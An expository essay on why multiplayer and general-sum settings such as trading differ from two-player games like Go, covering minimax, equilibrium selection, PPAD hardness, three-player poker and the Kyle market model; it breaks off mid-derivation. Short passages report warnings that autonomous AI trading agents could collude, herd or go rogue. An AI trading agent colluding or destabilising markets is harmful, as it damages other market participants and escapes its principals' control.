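# Why multiplayer and multi-agent settings matter for AI deployed in the real world, such as trading, and where game-playing results transfer

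## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A program that plays Go faces one opponent, whose gain is its loss, while a program that trades in a financial market faces many other traders at once. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, ranks the result as an important event in the history of intelligence. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found more than 15,000 accounts trading a single futures contract on the S&P 500 share index over four days in May 2010. Some looked like institutions building up a position, some bought and sold all day while holding almost nothing, and over 6,000 were so small that together they made up less than 1% of the volume.

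AI's best-known game victories, in chess, Go and heads-up poker, came in games with two players. Many of the jobs that people give AI systems, or propose to give them, are more like futures trading, which has many participants. Since about 2019, several groups of researchers have argued that this difference matters, often using trading as an example.

### Agents, games and equilibria

An agent is a person or program that observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. For example, a trading program might watch share prices and place orders to make money. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A policy can be as simple as "buy whenever the price drops 2% in a day" or as complex as a neural network that gives a probability to every legal Go move.

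Game theorists call a situation a game if each agent's result depends on the other agents' choices as well as its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In chess, for example, a win can be scored as +1 and a loss as −1. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not sum to zero, so the players can share some interests and conflict on others. For example, two drivers who reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends each want to cross first, but neither wants to crash. A multiplayer game, such as six-player poker, has three or more players, whether or not the payoffs sum to zero.

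Having more than two players and not being zero-sum are two separate ways a game can differ from chess, though writers on this subject often treat them as the same. Six-player poker with no house fee is still zero-sum, while a buyer and a seller haggling over a house may both end up better off. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the usual condition for a zero-sum game, that the rewards of all agents add up to zero, and this can hold for any number of agents. A market has more than two players, but it is less obvious whether its payoffs add up to zero.

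A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal odds for each shape.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error, making actions that led to higher reward more likely. For example, a program that earns a point only for a win gradually drops the openings that lose. In self-play, an agent trains by playing against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes the agent's past versions among these copies. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play without studying any human games.

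### How the argument's authors put it

Petosa and Balch (2019) note in one sentence of *Multiplayer AlphaZero* that many real-world applications, such as equity trading, involve more than two players. Balch was on leave at J.P. Morgan's AI research group at the time, which presumably influenced the choice of example. The paper adapts AlphaZero to three-player versions of tic-tac-toe and Connect 4 but contains no trading experiment.

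The same year, Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues (2019) went further in *Colosseum RL*, arguing that two-player zero-sum games rarely turn up in practical problems. Self-driving cars, marketplaces, teams of robots and the global economy, they wrote, all involve many agents, and one agent's success need not be another's failure. They worried that a Nash equilibrium may offer an agent little protection once there are more than two players. In a fair two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium can do no worse than tie on average, a guarantee that rests on the minimax theorem. Their counterexample for three players is Kuhn poker, a toy version of the card game, played with a four-card deck. In one equilibrium of that game, the first two players lose money to the third. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but both could come out ahead if they changed at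 the same time.

"Zero-sum games are rare", wrote Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. They generated 1,000 two-player games with two actions each, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1, and found that few came close to having a constant total payoff, which is strategically equivalent to being zero-sum. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar count. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some common interest.

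These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the situations an AI system will meet are not drawn uniformly from all possible games. A type of game can be rare among possible games but common in real life, or the reverse. Dafoe and colleagues also say that situations of pure conflict are relatively rare in the real world, but they present this as a belief.

Another statement of the argument comes from DeepMind's work on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and nobody can win without help from others. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues wrote in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) that most problems of interest are not purely adversarial. Their examples were route planning around congestion, contract negotiations and dealing with clients, but not trading. These statements of the argument are not fully independent,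 because Yoram Bachrach is an author of the Diplomacy paper, the alliance paper and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and several other names recur.

The field spent so long on two-player contests, which are unlike the real world, mostly because they are easier to study. Hughes and colleagues list three advantages: performance against a human expert is a clear measure of progress, the size of the game provides a natural scale of difficulty, and a player can in principle find a good strategy without adapting to its opponent. General-sum games have no agreed score, so it is hard to say which of two algorithms is better. Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure the resulting imbalance in research with a rough keyword search of citations. In machine learning and RL papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other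 multi-agent research. Even in machine learning, then, pure conflict accounted for a minority of the citations. The imbalance is clearest in the field's most famous results.

The argument has since moved from game-playing programs to AI agents in general. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. They cite financial trading and advice to military commanders as existing uses, but grant that deployed groups of advanced agents are still relatively rare.

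### Three claims that need separate tests

Three claims are bundled together here:

- Deployed systems meet several other agents, whose interests partly clash with theirs and partly coincide.
- The presence of those agents changes what good play is.
- Success at board games is therefore weak evidence about how a system will do in deployment.

Any of these ideas could be wrong even if the others are right. A system might work among thousands of others and still do best by ignoring them. Or the other systems might completely change what counts as good play, and the methods that produced a champion at Go might still work.

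Take the claim about other agents. The table sets out four settings that come up in this debate.

| Setting | The other agents | Where interests clash | Where interests coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | High-speed traders, market makers, institutions, small private investors | The price of each trade; who reaches a good offer first | Buyer and seller can both gain from a trade; nearly everyone needs the market to keep working |
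| Driving | Other drivers, human and automated; pedestrians | Who gets the gap in traffic or the parking space | Nobody wants a collision; everyone gains from shared conventions |
| Negotiation | The other side, and anyone either side could deal with instead | How to divide the value of the deal | Both sides prefer a good deal to no deal |
| Advertising auctions | Rival advertisers; the platform selling the space | Who gets the slot and what it costs | Bidders all pay less if all bid low; platform and advertiser both want advertisements that people respond to |

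Driving can involve both kinds of interest at once. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car trying to cross several lanes of busy traffic. The driver behind will make room only if the first car can be trusted to keep moving and not settle in the lane. Both would gain from this arrangement, but the lack of a believable promise prevents it, a problem that does not arise in chess.

The number of parties matters in negotiation even when each conversation has only two. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament in a simulated freight market where many negotiators looked for deals at once. Match rates collapsed, which earlier tests of learned negotiators could not have revealed because they involved only two parties. The market was synthetic, so the comparison between types of negotiator is more informative than the exact figures.

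Auctions also involve the relationship between users and their own software. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) analyses repeated games in which people tell learning agents how much they value the outcomes, and the agents then play for them. A user can sometimes do better by reporting the wrong values, because the report changes where everyone's play settles.

Shared interests within a group can harm outsiders. If the bidders in an auction all hold back, the seller gets a lower price. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

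The Dutch financial markets regulator, in AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), says that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading but fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not, and that human-designed approvals typically still apply. Ordinary investors may adopt AI trading agents before professionals do. In September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood announced trading agents for millions of its users, who can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Two months later, professional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while.

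A game that Hughes and colleagues call Gifting illustrates the claim that other agents change what good play is. Three players start with five chips each, in their own colours. On each turn a player must either give one of their starting chips to someone else or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners split a prize of 1. Giving a chip away only helps a rival, so throwing everything away is an equilibrium, and it leaves each player with a third of the prize. But two players who swap chips tie ahead of the third and get half the prize each, although either could accept the other's chips and give nothing back. The total payoff is fixed, as it is in chess, but with a third player in the game, two players can gain by trusting each other.

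*VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that take in images as well as text, distinguishes competitive from mixed-motive games by the skills they require. In competitive games, an agent must predict its opponents and resist exploitation. In mixed-motive games, where interests partly align, it must also infer hidden intentions, weigh its own interest against the common good and steer towards outcomes with high rewards. An agent could play chess perfectly without any of these additional skills, and its games would not reveal that they were missing.

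Still, the presence of other agents does not always change the best strategy. A program buying a few shares for a small investor is a price taker, meaning its orders are too small to move the price noticeably. It can take the price as given, so predicting the price is a single-agent problem. This may not hold when a hundred thousand small accounts run the same model and sell on the same morning. That is herding, in which many traders make the same trade at the same time and so enlarge the price move. The AFM gives a similar warning about firms whose models are too alike.

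The claim about evidence does not follow automatically from the other two. Shmakov and colleagues acknowledge a difficult case, Pluribus, a program that beat top human players at multiplayer poker with the same techniques that had won at the two-player game. They add that Pluribus is thought to be highly exploitable, meaning that the right opponent could win a lot from it. Anthony and colleagues offer a partial explanation for its success: poker forbids collusion, and players often fold until only two remain, so a full table is less of a multiplayer game than it appears.

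It is also unclear what better evidence would look like. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators have to test the whole system of interacting agents, since each adapts to the others. But it concedes that the number of possible states explodes as agents are added, and that existing benchmarks rely on simplified simulations. Replacing a board game, which represents a market poorly, with a multi-agent benchmark would therefore still mean testing on an approximation.

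### What could carry over from games

People who disagree about whether game results transfer often have different kinds of transfer in mind. Transfer can mean taking a trained policy, an algorithm, a research idea or a general skill gained in games and using it outside them.

A trained policy, the finished player, transfers least well. Petosa and Balch used the same algorithm and settings for both of their three-player games, but they had to train a separate network for each, which took about 18 hours each time. The network for three-player tic-tac-toe takes a three-by-five board as input, so it cannot process a Connect 4 grid or a list of share orders.

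The algorithm that produced the player transfers much better than the player itself. Going from one of those games to the other took a new training run but no new method. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of counterfactual regret minimization, a technique from research on programs for poker, a game of pure conflict. It later helped other researchers improve performance in games where players' interests partly coincide. People who say that "AlphaZero works in the real world" usually mean that the algorithm transfers, which can be true even if the trained Go player is useless outside Go.

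A research idea can stay in use after the algorithm that introduced it is replaced, though it gets harder to recognise. *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews uses of AlphaZero-style search on problems outside games. Many of these problems have only one player, so it is unclear what self-play means in them. Some researchers have the program compete against its own earlier results, which keeps part of the original idea. Many others say they use self-play but don't obviously do so, so a paper's own description is not good evidence that the idea carried over.

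A general skill, such as anticipating what others will do, is the most valuable thing that could transfer from games and the hardest to identify. Such transfer has become more plausible with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can act as a player or a trader when prompted, because one model can play many games without retraining. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compares how ten LLMs rank across six games. Their rankings in each game were similar to those on the benchmark's overall leaderboard, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. These results suggest a common strategic skill, at least from one game to another.

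The bargaining game in that set is the one closest to the settings in the table. The amount a model earned for itself in that game correlated with the overall ranking at 0.82, while the joint value its deals created for both sides correlated at 0.54. The stronger players were thus more reliably better at claiming a share than at enlarging the total, as critics of zero-sum research would predict, although the comparison covers only ten models.

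## What theory guarantees for two opposed players, and what is lost with more

For small games, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much other agents change what counts as good play, starting from a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 about two players with exactly opposed interests. The theorem helps explain why programs like AlphaZero could practise only against themselves and still beat opponents they had never faced. Most of its guarantees no longer hold when a third player joins or when the players' gains and losses don't cancel out.

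### The minimax theorem

In a simplified penalty kick in football, the kicker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper dives left or right at the same moment. If the keeper goes the wrong way, the kicker always scores. If the keeper guesses correctly, a shot to the left never goes in, while a shot to the right, the kicker's stronger side, goes in half the time. A kicker who always shoots right will score only half the time once the keeper expects it. But a kicker who shoots left at random one time in three scores two-thirds of the time, whichever way the keeper dives. The keeper can hold the kicker to the same two-thirds, wherever the kicker shoots, by diving left at random one time in three.

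Every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a number like this two-thirds. Write $A$ for the table of payoffs to the first player, $x$ for the probabilities with which that player chooses among the rows, and $y$ for the second player's probabilities over the columns. The minimax theorem, in the form that Hughes and colleagues give, is then

$$\max_x \min_y x^{T}Ay = \min_y \max_x x^{T}Ay = V$$

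The left side is the most the first player can be sure of winning if the opponent knows $x$ and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the least the second player can hold the first to if the first knows $y$. The theorem shows that revealing your plan, normally a disadvantage, does no harm here as long as the plan can include random choices. Game theorists call $V$ the value of the game.

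Every Nash equilibrium of the game is therefore worth the same amount, $V$, to the first player. There may be many equilibria, but neither player has a reason to prefer one to another.

Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, so the two players don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play. If the first player uses a strategy from one equilibrium and the second uses a strategy from another, the first player's strategy guarantees them at least $V$ and the second player's limits them to at most $V$. The result is therefore exactly $V$, and neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

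The most useful consequence for a game-playing program is that an equilibrium strategy earns at least $V$ on average against any opponent, even one who has read the program's code. It doesn't guarantee a big win, even against a weak opponent. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal odds only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In complicated games, an equilibrium strategy usually still beats human players because they stray far from equilibrium, as *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out.

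### Why self-play works for two opposed players

The theory of no-regret learning shows how a program can find such a strategy by practising against a copy of itself. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with everyone else's moves unchanged. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other players do. Hedge, a simple example, tracks the total each action would have earned and gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher totals. Counterfactual regret minimization, the technique from poker research, applies a similar idea at every decision point in a game.

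Two copies of a no-regret algorithm can play a zero-sum game until neither has an average regret above some small number ε. The first player's average winnings are then at least $V$ − ε, because some fixed action would have earned at least $V$ against the opponent's average play. The opponent's average regret is also at most ε, so no opponent could push the first player's average strategy more than ε below those average winnings. The average strategy therefore earns at least $V$ − 2ε against any opponent, including those the program has never played. More practice shrinks ε, which brings this guarantee closer to $V$.

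The average strategy over all rounds settles down, but the strategies in use at any moment can keep circling, for example from rock to paper to scissors and back. AlphaZero is also not a no-regret algorithm in this strict sense, so for programs like it the proof gives a reason to expect self-play to work, but not a guarantee.

In other games, no-regret learners approach a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over all the players' combined actions in which no player would earn more on average by ignoring it and committing to one action. The players' choices can depend on each other, as drivers' choices do at a traffic light. MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that learners can become correlated without an outside signal like the light, through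 their shared history of play.

Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. Crossing while the other waits is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10 to each driver. If a traffic light sends each driver first half the time, both average 0.5, and neither would do better by always going or always waiting. Without the light, if each driver goes half the time at random, they crash in a quarter of cases and each averages −2.25. Either would do better by always waiting. A program is in the same position if it leaves training with only its own strategy and nothing to coordinate it with the other players' strategies.

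### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table. For games outside this class, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou gave evidence in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding an equilibrium would sometimes take prohibitively long. They also asked whether economic agents could reach equilibrium. If no algorithm can find a game's equilibrium quickly, there is little reason to think that buyers and sellers will.

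The researchers measured the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium with a class of problems called PPAD. They did not use NP-hardness, the usual measure, because every finite game has at least one equilibrium and the only difficulty is finding it. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes PPAD as the class of problems whose solutions must exist because of a particular combinatorial principle. A maze of one-way corridors illustrates the principle. If no room has more than one way in or more than one way out, a path that starts in a room with no way in must end somewhere. But a short description can define a maze with an enormous number of rooms, and nobody knows a fast way to find the end of the path in every such maze. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class.

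This is true even with two players if their interests are not exactly opposed, as *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Chess-like games are therefore easier to analyse because they have two players who want opposite things, and neither feature is enough alone.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps less as the number of players grows. In an approximate equilibrium, players could still gain by switching strategy, but only up to some limit. In games with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best fast algorithms keep that limit to about 0.31 with two players and 0.5 with three. The limit approaches 1 as players are added, and a limit of 1 is worthless because no player could gain more than that. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves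 that for any limit below 1, there is some number of players at which no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee it, if a standard assumption about PPAD holds.

All these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. A proof that equilibria are hard to find would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question was still open on 3 December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). AI systems changed some of the related theory in 2026. Preprints from OpenAI and Anthropic reported refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how slow certain algorithms must be. Deng and colleagues rely on a version of the hypothesis for PPAD, which those results do not directly contradict. The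 *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also includes a proof of a PCP theorem for PPAD. Researchers had already shown that such a theorem would make approximate equilibria hard to compute, according to *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026).

These hardness results apply to the worst cases, though, and the games people care about may be much easier. MacQueen and Wright used an improved form of counterfactual regret minimization to train programs on a small three-player poker game. In every run, the programs came close enough to equilibrium that no player could gain more than 0.013 by switching strategies. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, that figure was 0.130. For games like this one, the bigger problem is how useful an equilibrium is once you have found it.

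### When players follow different equilibria

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the odd one out loses 2 and the other two gain 1 each, so the payoffs always add up to zero.

Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, since anyone who switches becomes the odd one out, and so is everyone playing tails. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin independently, so heads and tails both earn 0 on average. All three are worth 0 to every player. The table shows the average payoff to one player who follows the all-heads equilibrium or the coin-tossing one.

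| What the other two do | Payoff from always playing heads | Payoff from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both play heads | 0 | −1 |
| Both play tails | −2 | −1 |
| One plays heads, the other tails | +1 | +1 |
| Each tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

A player who follows the all-heads equilibrium loses 2 every time against two players who follow the all-tails equilibrium, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies. A player who tosses a coin does better in the worst case but still loses 1 on average against two players who both choose heads. No strategy can guarantee an average loss of less than 1, because a player who shows heads with probability $p$ loses an average of 2(1 − $p$) against two heads and 2$p$ against two tails, and at least one of those is 1 or more.

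The two sides of von Neumann's formula are no longer equal. The most a player can guarantee is −1. But if the other two had to announce their odds first, and then tossed separate coins, the player could always find a reply worth at least 0. Knowing the others' odds now helps the player, which it never does at equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game.

The other two players can both play tails without conspiring if they learned the game where everybody plays tails, as drivers learn which side of the road to use. The rules of this game don't determine which equilibrium to play, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection. Ge and colleagues use the same game at half the stakes, and note that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already used a three-player majority game to show how much changes with a third player.

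In poker, the choice between equilibria can also decide who pays whom. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, studied the toy game that Shmakov and colleagues later used as their counterexample. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of four cards, and there is a single round of betting with a bet of one chip. In the family of equilibria that they found, player 1 never opens the betting. Player 2 can then bluff with a weak card more or less often, and this choice fixes a number β between 0 and 1/4. The average winnings per hand are

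$$u_1=-\tfrac{1}{24}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\beta\right),\qquad u_2=-\tfrac{1}{48},\qquad u_3=\tfrac{1}{24}\left(1+\beta\right)$$

Player 2 loses 1/48 of a chip per hand whatever β it chooses, but its choice affects both of the other players. Raising β from 0 to 1/4 increases player 1's loss by half, and the extra money goes to player 3. The amount transferred is tiny, about one chip every 96 hands.

Mixing strategies from different equilibria can also hurt player 2. In one example from Szafron and colleagues, player 2 loses 1/32 of a chip per hand instead of 1/48 because player 3 is following another equilibrium in the same family. Player 2 can avoid this by bluffing equally often with both weak cards, but this only works if the other players stay within the family. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found that a player can also shift profit between opponents in an even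 smaller poker game if the pot is large enough, and suggested that this could matter in repeated play. A player who can shift profit to either opponent without losing any could, for example, use this as a bribe or a threat.

### Why a zero total is no protection

A game with more than two players can have the same problems as a non-zero-sum game even if its payoffs add up to zero. For example, we can add a third player to the game between the drivers at the bridge. This dummy player makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the drivers' payoffs, so the total is always zero. The dummy loses 1 when one driver crosses safely and gains 20 when they crash. The drivers have the same options and payoffs as before, so they have the same equilibria and the same problem.

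This works for any game. If the original players' payoffs are $u_1$ to $u_n$, the dummy receives

$$u_{n+1}=-(u_1+u_2+\dots+u_n)$$

Any two-player general-sum game can be rewritten as a three-player zero-sum game, which is just as hard to solve. So even if trading were exactly zero-sum once fees and every participant were counted, it would not have the guarantees that theory gives for two-player zero-sum games such as chess.

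Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the players form two opposed teams. Anagnostides and colleagues analyse games in which team-mates receive the same payoff and one team's gain is the other's loss. Team-mates choose independently, as partners do in the card game bridge. With one player on each team, this is the easy case that von Neumann's theorem covers. With two on each team, finding an equilibrium to high precision is PPAD-complete, as it is for general-sum games. The problem would be easy again if each pair could act as a single player, so the difficulty comes from team-mates being unable to coordinate fully.

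Players can also benefit from alliances when the total payoff is fixed. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games with constant total payoffs and fixed one player's strategy. In 54% of the games, some choice of that strategy put the other two in a social dilemma, where both would gain from cooperating but greed or fear gave each a reason not to. One of their examples is the heads-or-tails game with the payoffs rescaled. If the fixed player always shows heads, the other two can both play tails and get 1 each. But neither wants to be the only one playing tails, and RL agents learned to show heads too from almost every starting point. That earned them 0 in the units used above, and they missed the best result available because it required both of them to play tails.

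### Games that nearly split into pairs

These examples show what can go wrong, and it does not follow that it usually will. MacQueen and Wright asked which multiplayer games are safe for self-play. They measure the danger by a strategy's vulnerability, the difference between what it earns among its training partners and what it earns against the worst possible set of new opponents:

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s)=u_i(s)-\min_{s'_{-i}}u_i(s_i,s'_{-i})$$

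Here $s_i$ is the player's own strategy, $s$ is the full set of strategies from training, and $s'_{-i}$ is the new opponents' strategies. In the heads-or-tails game, a player's vulnerability is 2 when following the all-heads equilibrium and 1 when following the coin-tossing one.

Some games with more than two players split into pairwise contests. Each player meets each rival in a separate two-player game, uses the same action in all of them, and adds up the results. If the total payoff is constant, no-regret self-play approaches a true Nash equilibrium in these games, so a program loses nothing when it faces opponents whose play isn't correlated the way its training partners' was.

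But the program can still be vulnerable, as in their game Offense-Defense. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other, and player 0 either relaxes or defends. An undefended victim loses a point to the attacker. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out, and player 0 relaxes. If only one of them switches to attacking player 0, it gains nothing overall because it loses a point to the other. But if both switch, player 0 loses 2 points. Player 0 could have defended without losing any points, but had no reason to in this equilibrium.

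MacQueen and Wright therefore add a condition: the players' strategies must also be close to an equilibrium within each pairwise contest. Write γ for the most that anyone could gain by deviating in a single contest, and δ for the largest gap between the real payoffs and those of the nearest game that splits into pairs. With $n$ players, they prove that

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i\le (n-1)\gamma+2\delta$$

The heads-or-tails game fails this test badly. Whether a player is the odd one out depends on both other players' choices together, so no sum of pairwise contests can reproduce it. The nearest game that splits into constant-sum pairs gives every player the same fixed payoff whatever they do, so δ is 1.5 and the bound is 3, although the worst actual vulnerability is only 2.

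The results for poker are much better. MacQueen and Wright ran self-play training 900 times on three-player Leduc poker, a game with eight cards and two betting rounds. Across the learned strategies, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound on vulnerability of about 0.026. On average, the bounds were 2.5 times the actual vulnerability. They repeated the test on a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on conventions between partners, and found much higher values of both δ and γ. This matches what is already known about the two games, since strategies learned through self-play work well with unfamiliar players in poker but badly in Hanabi.

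This can work even if the whole game does not split into pairs. The payoffs in Bad Card, another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, cannot be divided into pairwise contests across the whole game, but they can be if nobody makes the obvious mistake of folding a winning card. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that competent players of multiplayer Texas hold 'em likewise keep to a part of the game that nearly splits into pairs. That would help explain the success of Pluribus, and it fits Anthony and colleagues' observation that players often fold until only two remain.

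The full game is too large to check. The Leduc figures also measure how each program would do against others that learned in the same way, so they give little evidence of how it would do against a human with unusual habits or an opponent trying to do damage. A developer who wanted to apply the result to a market or road traffic would first have to write down the payoffs and show that they nearly split into separate payoffs between pairs of players.

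### Securing an equal share

Ge and colleagues set a lower goal for a learner in a multiplayer game, which is to earn at least an equal share on average. In a symmetric game, where every seat has the same options and prospects, that share is $C/n$ for $n$ players dividing a fixed total $C$. They show that even this goal can be out of reach unless the opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the learner to study them and adapt.

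A three-player game where the odd one out wins 2 and the others lose 1 each shows most clearly why the learner's opponents need to share a strategy. If one opponent always plays heads and the other always plays tails, the learner always matches one of them and loses 1. If both opponents use the same strategy, the learner can copy it and, by symmetry, expect an equal share, and the best reply to that strategy does at least as well. But to copy its opponents, the learner must know what they are doing, which it can never find out from self-play from scratch.

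Real opponents rarely share a strategy, but Ge and colleagues argue that drawing them at random from a large pool has nearly the same effect. If a casino fills a table of $n$ players at random from a pool of $N$, facing the other $n$ − 1 is, on average, almost the same as facing $n$ − 1 copies of the pool's average strategy. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 2($n$ − 2)²/$N$, or 0.0032 for a six-player table and a pool of 10,000. The argument needs random seating, so it would not cover a firm that meets the same few rivals every day. It also would not cover roles as different as buyer and seller, unless a player took each role at random and cared only about the average across roles.

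When the opponents' common strategy stays fixed, a player using the Hedge algorithm gets an equal share after enough games. If that strategy drifts, other learning methods can still achieve this, provided the total drift grows more slowly than the number of games. If the opponents change faster than that, the player can limit its losses by copying what one of them did last time.

Ge and colleagues then compared self-play with a learner that computes the best reply to the population. In the heads-or-tails game, the population played one side 51% of the time. Self-play settled on the less popular side in about half of 100 runs, so it lost slightly on average. Starting self-play from the population's own strategy did not fix this. The losses were much larger in a 30-player game with three actions, where one action wins only if few players choose a certain alternative. Self-play always converged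 on that action, which was the right choice against copies of itself. But about 40% of the population chose the alternative, so self-play lost 12.67 per game on average, while the best reply earned 1.

The researchers built both games to expose this weakness, so the results do not show how often self-play fails in games people play. They also gave the learner the population's exact odds, which a driver or trader would have to estimate from the behaviour of others who are also adjusting.

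## What kind of game trading is

Trading is close to a zero-sum game in money terms, but many people who trade want something other than a profit from it. Suppose that in spring a farmer agrees to sell a baker 100 tonnes of wheat in autumn at £200 a tonne. If the market price in autumn is £230, the farmer is £3,000 worse off than without the deal and the baker is £3,000 better off. If the price falls to £170, the farmer is £3,000 better off and the baker £3,000 worse off. The gains and losses always cancel out, yet both sides can be right to sign, because the deal makes the farmer's income and the baker's costs more predictable.

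### Who trades and why

Investors and borrowers trade to move money forward or backward in time. Hedgers, such as the farmer and the baker, trade to get rid of a risk, and gamblers trade for excitement. *Trading and Electronic Markets* (Harris, 2015) separates these traders from people who trade only because they expect to profit. Informed traders estimate an asset's value better than others do, or get the news earlier. Market makers, also called dealers, offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. Others try to guess which orders are about to arrive and trade ahead of them.

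The accounting is harder for shares because companies pay dividends and a whole market can rise. Harris therefore measures performance against an index that weights each company by its total value. If the index gains 8% in a year and half the money in the market gains 10%, the other half must have gained 6%. Trading costs then make the combined return negative relative to the index.

Informed traders therefore can't all profit from trading with one another. They need someone to trade with who has another reason to trade. Market makers lose money to informed traders and recover it by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices for everyone, so even a hedger who never deals directly with an informed trader helps to cover those losses. The hedger may still find this a fair price for insurance. A program rewarded only in money gets no benefit from insurance, so if it is no better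 informed than its rivals, its best move will often be not to trade.

### The Kyle model

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, put three of these roles into a small model: one informed trader, a crowd of noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price. The noise traders stand in for people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. In its simplest version there is one round of trading:

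1. The asset has a true value $v$, measured as the difference from what everyone expected. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_v$.
2. The informed trader sees $v$ and orders $x=\beta v$ units, where a negative order is a sale. The number $\beta$ is the trader's intensity.
3. Noise traders order a random amount $u$, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_u$.
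4. The market makers see only the total, $x+u$, and set the price $p=\lambda(x+u)$. The number $\lambda$ is the price impact of each unit ordered.
5. The informed trader earns $(v-p)x$.

The noise orders average zero, so the informed trader expects to earn $(v-\lambda x)x$. A larger order earns a profit on more units but worsens the price on all of them. The best order is $x=v/(2\lambda)$, so the intensity is $1/(2\lambda)$.

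Competition forces the market makers to set the price equal to their best estimate of $v$, so on average they break even. The more of the total that comes from the informed trader, the more it tells them about $v$. Their estimate works out as

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\sigma_v^2}{\beta^2\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

The two conditions give $\beta=\sigma_u/\sigma_v$ and $\lambda=\sigma_v/(2\sigma_u)$. If both standard deviations are 1, the intensity $\beta$ is 1 and the price impact $\lambda$ is 0.5. On average, the informed trader earns 0.5 per round, the noise traders lose 0.5, and the market makers break even.

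Noise traders give the informed trader what Kyle calls camouflage. If their orders double in size, the informed trader can double its own orders without moving the price any further, and its profits double too. Kyle says the model is "not quite a game theoretic one", because the market makers follow a pricing rule without pursuing a goal of their own. Two or more market makers bidding against each other for the orders would arrive at the same price.

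### A prisoner's dilemma inside a zero total

With a second informed trader, the market contains a conflict that the single-trader version doesn't have. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, work through this case. Both traders see $v$, and neither sees the other's order before choosing its own. With both standard deviations equal to 1, trader $i$ earns on average

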